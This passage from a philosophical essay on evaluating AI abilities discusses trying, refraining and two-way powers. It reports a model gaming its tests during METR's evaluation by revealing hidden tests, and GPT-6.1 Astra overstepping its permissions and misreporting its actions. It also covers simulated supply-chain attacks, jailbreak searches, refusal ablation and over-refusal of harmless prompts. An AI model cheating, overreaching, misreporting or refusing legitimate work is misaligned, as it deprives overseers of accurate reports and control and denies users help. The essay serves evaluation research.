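| Following the instruction to pick a random number | 57 | 52 | 54 | No |
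| Multiplying | 782 | 816 | 782 | Yes |

The model whose answers are always one too high gets every sum wrong but correctly counts as trying. To test the model that was told to output 57, the evaluator has to change only the question in the prompt. If she reapplied the whole strategy, the number in the instruction would change to the new answer, 58, and a model that was only copying would appear to be adding. To confirm that the model is copying, she can change the 57 in the instruction to 61 and see whether the model outputs 61.

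A model that picks a number at random can pass by luck. If it is equally likely to pick any of the 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60, the chance that it repeats 57 for the new wording and gives a different number for the new sum is 1/11 × 10/11, or about 8 per cent. With three new wordings instead of one, the chance falls below 0.1 per cent.

The multiplying model shows that the test is looser than the definition. It passes because its outputs depend on the numbers and not on the wording, but 782 is not best explained as an attempt to add 23 and 34. Harding and Sharadin's general advice is that, to rule out a rival explanation, an evaluator needs a change for which the two explanations make different predictions. Here she could ask for 22 + 35, to which an adder would answer 57 again and a multiplier would answer 770.

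### Right answers that stay the same

That question creates a difficulty, however. The evaluator changed the query and the adder's output stayed the same, so according to the test the adder was not trying to add. The fault is more obvious when a task has only two possible answers. Suppose a model has to say whether a number is even or odd. It says that 23 is odd, and when the evaluator changes the number to 25, it says "odd" again. Both answers are right, and a model that changed its answer would be wrong.

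The evaluator could use only changes that alter the right answer, such as 23 to 24. But then the test favours correct answers. Imagine a model that always tries and is right 80 per cent of the time, with its mistakes independent of one another. If it is wrong about 23 and right about 24, it says "even" both times, and the test discards its mistake as a non-attempt. The two answers differ only when both are right, which has a probability of 0.64, or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.04. Among the outputs that the test keeps, the share of right answers is therefore

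$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94$$

The model's score is 94 per cent when it should be 80. The test was supposed to identify attempts whether or not they succeed, but when there are only two possible answers, a wrong answer can look like one given without regard to the question.

Random sampling causes a similar distortion when there are many possible answers, because the output may change even if the prompt doesn't. Suppose that a model always tries to add, answers 57 on half its runs, and spreads the other half evenly over fifty wrong numbers. If its first answer was 57, it has a 50 per cent chance of giving the same answer to the new wording. If its first answer was wrong, that chance is only 1 per cent. The test keeps only the runs where the answer stays the same, which are about 25 per cent of all runs with a right answer and 0.5 per cent with a wrong one, so the model scores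 98 per cent. The score is this high because the model rarely repeats a wrong answer.

The evaluator can reduce this problem by running each version of the question a hundred times and comparing the overall results. If 57 is the most common answer to both wordings and 58 is the most common answer to the new sum, the model is evidently adding, though not very well. UNIFORM would not give any answer much more often than the others. However, this method tests the model with a given prompt rather than a single run, so if a model sometimes adds and sometimes guesses, it can't show which runs were which. For tasks such as writing a poem, where two outputs are almost never identical, the evaluator also has to decide which differences count as a change.

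Harding and Sharadin present their test as one way to apply the definition and admit that it won't always be adequate. The test needs one change that matters to the task and one that doesn't, and some abilities don't allow both. For example, the ability to name the capital of Australia involves a single query, and asking about France would test a different ability. They say translation has the same problem because they think any change matters there. This seems too pessimistic, since an evaluator can keep the sentence the same and reword the request to translate it. They also grant that it is unclear how much rewording would show that a model isn't reciting a memorised answer.

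Behaviour also can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. A model that looked up the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in a memorised table would behave, on those queries, exactly like a model that calculated them. Harding and Sharadin accept that both can do two-digit addition, since a method that gives the right answer in every case is a way of having the ability. They take the difference more seriously for capabilities such as understanding a language, where a model that understands the language might respond identically to one that is only sensitive to which words tend to occur together. In such cases they recommend looking inside the model, and they leave open whether researchers will find anything there that corresponds to trying.

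### Throwing away the rest

Their protocol for evaluators uses the test as a filter. The evaluator writes many queries and runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions. She checks each output with a test she registered in advance and discards those that are not directed at the task. The model can do X if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, and otherwise it can't. Registering the test in advance prevents her from deciding after she sees the failures that they weren't real attempts.

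The filter also lets her separate two effects of a prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by raising *a*, the probability that a model attempts the intended task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning raises *c*, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Other researchers had already needed a similar distinction. When Andy Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that get round refusals in 2023, they counted a prompt as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the forbidden task, even if, for example, its instructions for building a bomb would not have worked.

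Carro and colleagues adopted other parts of this account in their framework for describing evaluations, including background conditions and prompting strategies. But the main elements they list don't include a check on whether each output was an attempt. An evaluator could therefore describe every element and still report a score that mixes refusals with failed attempts.

Discarding outputs can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model attempts 50 of 100 queries and gets 45 of them right. Its raw score is 45 per cent, and its score on attempts is 90 per cent. Neither figure tells us how it would do if it attempted all 100, because the 50 it left alone may be harder. If it would get 20 per cent of those right, it would gain another 10 correct answers and score 55 per cent overall. In general, if it would get a share *u* of the unattempted queries right, its score on all of them would be

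$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times u$$

which can be anything from 45 to 95 per cent. The raw score amounts to assuming that *u* is 0, and the score on attempts amounts to assuming that it is 0.9.

Harding and Sharadin warn that a result is less reliable the more outputs the evaluator has discarded, and that she should be wary if the model attempts only a narrow range of queries. They are right, but collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. With 1,000 queries and 500 attempts, the standard error of the 90 per cent success rate falls from about 4 points to about 1, but the evaluator still doesn't know how the model would do on the 500 queries it didn't attempt.

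The protocol can even reward prompts that discourage attempts. Suppose the evaluator tries one prompt that gets the model to answer all 100 queries, 55 of them correctly, and another that tells it to answer only if certain, which produces the 50 attempts and 45 right answers. The protocol requires only that there be *some* set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries, so it credits the model with the second prompt's 90 per cent, even though that prompt produced fewer right answers. Knowing which questions it can answer is a valuable ability, but it isn't the one the evaluator set out to measure.

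In the extreme case, the model never attempts the task. If a prompt tells it to reply "no" to every question, none of its outputs are directed at adding, so it has no failed attempts. It then satisfies a literal reading of the definition, which requires the model to succeed whenever its output is directed at the task. Even UNIFORM would qualify. If its generator starts from the same seed each time, its output never changes with the query. If the seed varies, its output changes with the wording as well as the query. In either case, the test discards nearly all of its outputs, leaving no exceptions to the rule.

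Harding and Sharadin obviously don't intend this, and their warning about narrow ranges suggests how to prevent it. An evaluator can require the model to attempt some minimum share of the queries, spread across easy and hard ones. The definition then depends on *a* as well as *c*, so refusals count against a model once there are enough of them. This also settles the case of the model whose refusal training worked perfectly, because that model never reaches the minimum. The additional proposal about available actions isn't needed for that case.

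### Runs in which the model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on what the evaluator discards. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. METR calculated the horizon in three ways and considers none of the results robust.

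| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | What this assumes about the model without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in its other runs |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | It would have succeeded |

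Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By contrast, 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

The figures differ so much because how cheating is counted, like how refusals are counted, can decide the result on a long task. If a model cheats in eight of ten runs on a 16-hour task and succeeds honestly in one of the other two, its success rate is 10 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the runs with cheating are excluded, and 90 per cent if cheating counts as success.

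CAMA supports discarding the cheating runs. When a model copies an expected answer out of a hidden file, the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at satisfying the scorer. An evaluator could check this by putting a wrong answer in the file and seeing whether the model submits it, much as she checks the instruction to output 57. But discarding these runs gives an estimate of 71 hours with by far the widest interval, whose upper end is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR explains that discarding them left it with no data for several informative long tasks. Its suite had just 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, even after METR (2026) had added some in January. Without results on those long tasks, the estimate depends on extending a trend from shorter ones.

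Whether it is fair to discard the runs with cheating also depends on why the model cheats. If it cheats mainly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, the remaining runs overstate its ability and 11.3 hours may be closer to the truth. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, the remaining runs are a better guide. For its overall judgement, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

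Comparisons between models are harder still, because some cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11 per cent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 39 per cent and xAI's Grok had 78 per cent. These rates may not carry over to METR's tasks. If they did, discarding the runs with cheating would leave 89 of every 100 runs from Claude Opus 5.5 and only 22 from Grok, and those 22 might come mostly from tasks that Grok found easy.

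METR has since extended its measurements in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Having more long tasks makes it less likely that discarding will leave none, but it doesn't help if a model cheats on all of them.

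It would be better to get honest attempts in the first place. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" are sometimes effective. On CAMA, such an instruction changes the background conditions but not the capability. If it works, the evaluator can observe how the model does on tasks where she would otherwise have to assume an answer.

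## Two-way powers and the ability to refrain

Many instructions require a model to refrain from something, such as "do your own work," "don't guess" or "leave these files alone." The conditional analysis extends easily to these cases. S can refrain from X if and only if S would not do X if S tried not to. Some philosophers object that no conditional can capture the difference between a person who keeps quiet and a fire that has gone out. They hold that agents have two-way powers, which an agent can either exercise or not exercise in the same circumstances.

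### Fire, medicine and singing

A fire that touches dry straw has to burn it, but a person who is able to speak and has a listener can still stay silent. Aristotle drew a related contrast in book Theta of his *Metaphysics*. Heat can only heat, whereas a doctor can use medical knowledge to heal or harm a patient, because anyone who understands health also understands its absence. *Introduction* (2026), which opens a journal issue on two-way powers, explains the puzzle this raised. If a doctor's knowledge took effect whenever a patient was near, as fire heats any wax near it, the doctor would heal and harm the patient at the same time. Aristotle's answer was that desire or choice determines which the doctor does.

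Language models have powers for opposite effects in roughly this sense. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that only an expert in arithmetic can lie about it. If we tell a model to give wrong answers to 20 questions with four options each, and it gets all 20 wrong, it very probably knows something about the subject, even if only that some options are absurd. Someone guessing at random would get them all wrong only 0.3 per cent of the time. The model can use the same knowledge to score well when we ask for right answers. But the user's instruction determines which it does, whereas the doctor chooses which effect to produce.

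Anthony Kenny was one of the few analytic philosophers to discuss two-way powers in the 1970s, and others took them up again after 2000. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, follows Kenny in holding that an act is in someone's power if she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. The power to make an omelette is two-way, because it is up to a cook with eggs and a frying pan whether she makes one. Hearing is a one-way power, because someone with good ears will hear a bell that rings nearby. Alvarez also explains why a two-way power can't be a pair of one-way powers. A one-way power operates whenever its conditions are in place, so a cook with a one-way power to make omelettes and another to refrain would do both at once.

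In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) makes the stronger claim that every action is the exercise of a power that the agent could have left unexercised at that very moment, even with all prior conditions exactly the same. Water must dissolve copper sulphate when the conditions are right, but a singer with an audience can sing or not. Steward thinks that if earlier events had already settled that the singer would sing, the singer would have nothing left to settle, and her singing would be something that happened rather than something she did. Steward therefore has to deny that determinism is true of actions, a question Alvarez leaves open.

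Kim Frost objected that the idea of a two-way power is unstable. If one description covers both ways of using the power, it is a one-way power, and if no description does, it is two one-way powers. Steward accepts that singing is the only manifestation of the power to sing. For her, the "two ways" are the two ways things might go for someone who has the power and the chance to use it. This answers the objection as Frost stated it, but her account then depends entirely on the claim that either could happen with everything else the same.

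### Trying not to

Those who explain ability by conditionals or dispositions reject that claim. They say that a singer who sang could have stayed silent if she was disposed to stay silent when she tried to. If she had stayed silent, her wishes or reasons would have been slightly different, but they do not consider this a problem.

The conditional "S would not do X if S tried not to" is not enough to describe refraining, because refraining is more than not doing something. A man who knows no Dutch would not speak Dutch if he tried not to, but he isn't refraining from speaking it. Similarly, a model too weak to write malware satisfies the conditional, but its refusals are not evidence of restraint. The closest conditional counterpart to a two-way power is therefore a pair of conditionals, that S would do X if S tried to and that S would not do X if S tried not to.

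Compulsions raise the same problem for the ability to refrain that Lehrer's phobia example raised for the ability to act. The conditional analysis gives the right result for someone with hiccups, who tries to stop, hiccups anyway, and so fails the conditional. But a kleptomaniac might be unable to bring herself to try to leave a scarf on the shelf, even though she would leave it there if she tried. She satisfies the conditional and still seems unable to refrain.

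Alvarez doubts that real compulsives are like this. They often plan carefully and stop when stopping suits them, and behavioural therapy starts by getting them to refrain, which would be impossible if they couldn't. She also points out that we have no measure of how well someone can resist a desire apart from whether they resist it. To tell "would not" from "could not", she changes the person's reasons. A mother runs into a burning house to save her children and says she could not have held back. But if someone had told her that running in would make her children more likely to die, she would surely have stayed outside. The mother lacked a motive for refraining, and Alvarez insists that people need a motive to use an ability, but not to have it.

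Alvarez rejects conditional accounts of two-way powers because they make the ability to do otherwise depend on factors outside the agent's control. Yet her test is a conditional about what the mother would have done. She can consistently treat the conditional as evidence of an ability and not as a definition of one. This evidence is stronger in some cases than in others. A drug user who doesn't inject while a policeman is watching has shown that he can resist his craving in those conditions. It is less clear whether he could have resisted it alone at home, since the policeman's presence may have helped him.

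### Frankfurt's intervener

Harry Frankfurt described another kind of obstacle in 1969. In Steward's version of the story, Jones kills Smith with an axe for reasons of his own. Unknown to Jones, Black is watching him. If Jones had been about to do anything else, Black would have interfered with Jones's brain to make sure that Smith died by Jones's hand. Black never has to act. Frankfurt wanted to show that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided, and the story is also a test for any account of refraining.

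Whether the conditional "Jones would not kill Smith if he tried not to" is true depends on Black's timing. If Black would wait until Jones tried to put down the axe and then take control of his arm, the conditional is false. But if Black would act at the first sign of hesitation, Jones would never get as far as trying. To imagine him trying, we have to imagine that Black missed the sign, and then Jones would spare Smith. The conditional is then true, although Smith was just as certain to die. A difference of a second or so in Black's plans should not decide whether Jones could have refrained.

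The new dispositionalists can say that Jones kept the general ability to refrain, because Black would only have stopped him from exercising it, much as packing stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Steward replies that "kill" is ambiguous. If Black had taken over, Jones would have caused Smith's death only in the way the axe did, without acting. Jones could therefore have refrained from the action of killing Smith, even though he could not avoid being a cause of the death. Alvarez similarly denies that making someone's finger move on a trigger is making him fire. Shabo's *Agency without Avoidability* opposes this line of reply, which relies on the view that behaviour counts as an action only if the agent could have avoided it.

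We can build a version of Black in a few lines of code. Suppose a model refuses a certain request on 30 per cent of runs. A program reads each reply and, if it is a refusal, discards it and reruns the model until it gets something else. On the other 70 per cent of runs, the program does nothing, and the model's calculations are exactly what they would have been without it. If the model is its weights and architecture, the program makes no difference to whether it could have refused on those runs. But the whole system of model and program could not have refused. The puzzle about Jones is harder because we can't so easily choose what counts as part of Jones.

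### Fixed noise and free noise

Steward's central claim, that an agent in a given state can either act or refrain, is hard to check for people because nobody can put a singer back into exactly the state she was in before she sang. An evaluator can do this with a language model. When the weights, the prompt and the sampling noise are fixed, the model can produce only one output, so by Steward's standard it has no two-way power.

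If the noise can vary, the same model may comply on one run and refuse on the next, but Steward has a reason not to count this as a two-way power either. In an earlier book she said that a lump of radium might have a two-way power, since it can emit a particle at a given moment or not. She now thinks that was a mistake. Radium has a general power to emit particles, but nothing about the radium or its surroundings explains why it emits one at a particular moment, so it is odd to credit it with a power to do so *at that time*. Water, by contrast, has the power to dissolve salt right now, because we only need to add the salt.

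A model resembles the water in one respect and the radium in another. Suppose it refuses a request on 30 per cent of runs, and on 98 per cent when the prompt adds that the user is a child. The increase is the model's doing, since it comes from how the weights respond to the new information. But whether the model refuses on a particular run with the first prompt depends on the numbers the sampler draws. If we replaced the pseudo-random generator with a device that measures radioactive decay, nothing would settle the output beforehand, and the model would have two open futures but no more control than before.

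A similar worry about people is often called the luck objection. If a person's motives do not settle what they do, their action may seem a matter of luck. Alvarez replies that it could be a matter of choice instead. That reply is much less promising for a model, because we know that the sampler picks each token, and Harding and Sharadin do not count the sampler as part of the model.

### What compatibilists reply

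Compatibilists think that circumstances can count as the same even if some physical details differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List holds that what an agent can do is what is possible holding fixed all the facts at the level of agents, but not all the physical facts. A woman can speak and can also stay silent if her beliefs, wishes and situation fit with either, even if the exact state of her brain fits with only one. A description of goals and beliefs would not include a random seed, so at the level of agents, a model that has received a single prompt may be able to comply and also able to refuse.

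In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List recommends asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, rather than whether its algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour unpredictable. Frank Martela, also in 2025, applied a similar three-part standard to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and to imaginary military drones. He concluded that both have what he calls functional free will.

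A sampled model easily meets the requirement of alternatives, because any description that leaves out the random seed leaves several outputs possible, whatever the model is like. So on this approach, whether a model has a two-way power depends mostly on whether it has control, which shows in whether its behaviour changes with the reasons it has. We can test for that without deciding whether the model has free will. For example, we could compare how often a shop's chatbot mentions a rival's product when it is told to and when it is told not to.

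| Mentions it when told to | Mentions it when told not to | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | The model can do either |
| 95% | 90% | It may be unable to refrain |
| 3% | 2% | It may be unable to mention it, so its silence is not restraint |
| 50% | 50% | Its behaviour varies, but the instruction doesn't control it |

The last model has the most alternatives open to it on any run, and it shows no more control than a coin.

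### Leaving questions, words and requests alone

A model that doesn't know an answer ought to say so. In 2025 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, which tests this with 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false or essential information is missing. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were little better at abstaining, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it by 24 per cent on average. Careful instructions to abstain helped but did not eliminate the failures, which suggests that in some cases the models could have abstained but didn't, while in others they were closer to being unable to.

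One reason for not abstaining is that it seldom pays. Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

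points for giving it, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and it is worth answering only with more than 75 per cent confidence. OpenAI gave an example of the difference that abstaining makes. On a test of factual questions, its model o4-mini left 1 per cent unanswered and got 75 per cent wrong, while a later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, left 52 per cent unanswered and got 26 per cent wrong. They had almost the same share of right answers, 24 and 22 per cent. This doesn't show that o4-mini could have held back, since the later model has different weights.

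Instructions to avoid a word or topic are hard to follow partly because they have to name it. Louis Castricato and colleagues called this the pink elephant problem in 2024. They told chatbots to avoid one subject and discuss another instead, and further training brought a 13-billion-parameter model up to the level of GPT-4 on their test. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models' internal representation of the word was weaker when he told them not to think about it, but still stronger than for words he had not mentioned. They kept the word out of the text but not entirely out of their internal processing, much as people told not to think of a white bear still think of it.

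An attempt to avoid something can be easier to recognise than an attempt to do something. Suppose a user asks a model for 200 words without the letter *e*. Ordinary English prose of that length contains more than a hundred *e*s, so if the reply contains two, the model has evidently tried and failed, whereas if it contains 110, the model has probably ignored the instruction.

Refusing is valuable only if the model also helps when it should. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. A larger test by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024 found that the models that refused the most harmful requests also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. The models of that time differed mostly in how readily they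 refused, and much less in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Being quick to refuse is a poor sort of control, since a model that refused everything would do no harm but would also help no one.

Researchers have also made models that are nearly unable to refuse. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models and found in each a single direction in its internal activations that largely governed refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Such an altered model is a better counterpart to the kleptomaniac than an ordinary model that sometimes complies, because the researchers know they disabled something the model used to refrain.

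### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back when the company tested it, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. The model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between preventing laziness and preventing overreach.

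Reports of such faults switch easily between *did not* and *could not*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the model once as "unable to accurately inform users" about its actions and elsewhere as "failing" to do so. It also reports that the model went ahead without permission only "occasionally". If so, the model must have stayed within its limits on other occasions, unlike someone with hiccups, who cannot refrain from hiccuping.

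The user wants the agent to refrain throughout the job. An agent can reveal a secret in one step, but to keep it, the agent must refrain at every step. An agent that oversteps only once in 1,000 steps on average will therefore probably overstep at least once in a 1,000-step job.

The trade-off Jain described between persistence and overstepping is also a clue. An agent that keeps working after a failed download is being persistent, but one that enters a folder it was told to leave alone is overstepping. If every gain in persistence brings more overstepping, the model may be poor at distinguishing obstacles from limits, like the models that refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Or it may distinguish them well but give the limits too little weight. Jain's remarks fit either explanation.

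Tests of refraining have to leave the agent free to misbehave. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. He wakes and stays gladly, not knowing that the door is locked. Alvarez says that the man's choice to stay was up to him but that leaving was not. An agent in a sealed computer system is in a similar position, so the fact that it never leaves is almost no evidence about whether it would respect a limit. Filters also spoil the evidence because, like Black in Frankfurt's example, they would step in if the agent were going to do otherwise.

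The AI Security Institute avoided both problems when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It simulated the surroundings, so the model could attack without harming anyone, and it switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. Mint reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach targets through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore held back in about 71 per cent of runs, so nothing compelled it to attack, but this doesn't show that it held back *because* the targets were off limits, since a model that attacked at random would also hold back on some runs.

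An evaluator could test whether the model is able to refrain by changing its reasons while leaving its tools in place, as Alvarez does with the mother. The evaluator might state plainly which systems are off limits, or say who would suffer from an attack. If the attack rate were still 29.2 per cent, ten runs in a row without an attack would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. Ten such runs would therefore be fair evidence that the model could refrain and that, in the earlier runs, it had missed the limit or given it too little weight.

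Evidence that the model could *not* refrain would be a rate that stayed roughly the same under every wording and every reason she tried. The model would also list the forbidden systems correctly when asked separately, which would rule out a misunderstanding. The strongest evidence would be written reasoning that included a plan to stay within bounds, followed by actions that broke the plan, as the two stray *e*s break an otherwise careful text. Even this would be evidence only about the prompts she had tried.

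OpenAI plans to look for the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults and keep refining the underlying model. Even if a later version stays within its limits, the version OpenAI shelved may have been unable to, as Lehrer is in his example before he is cured.
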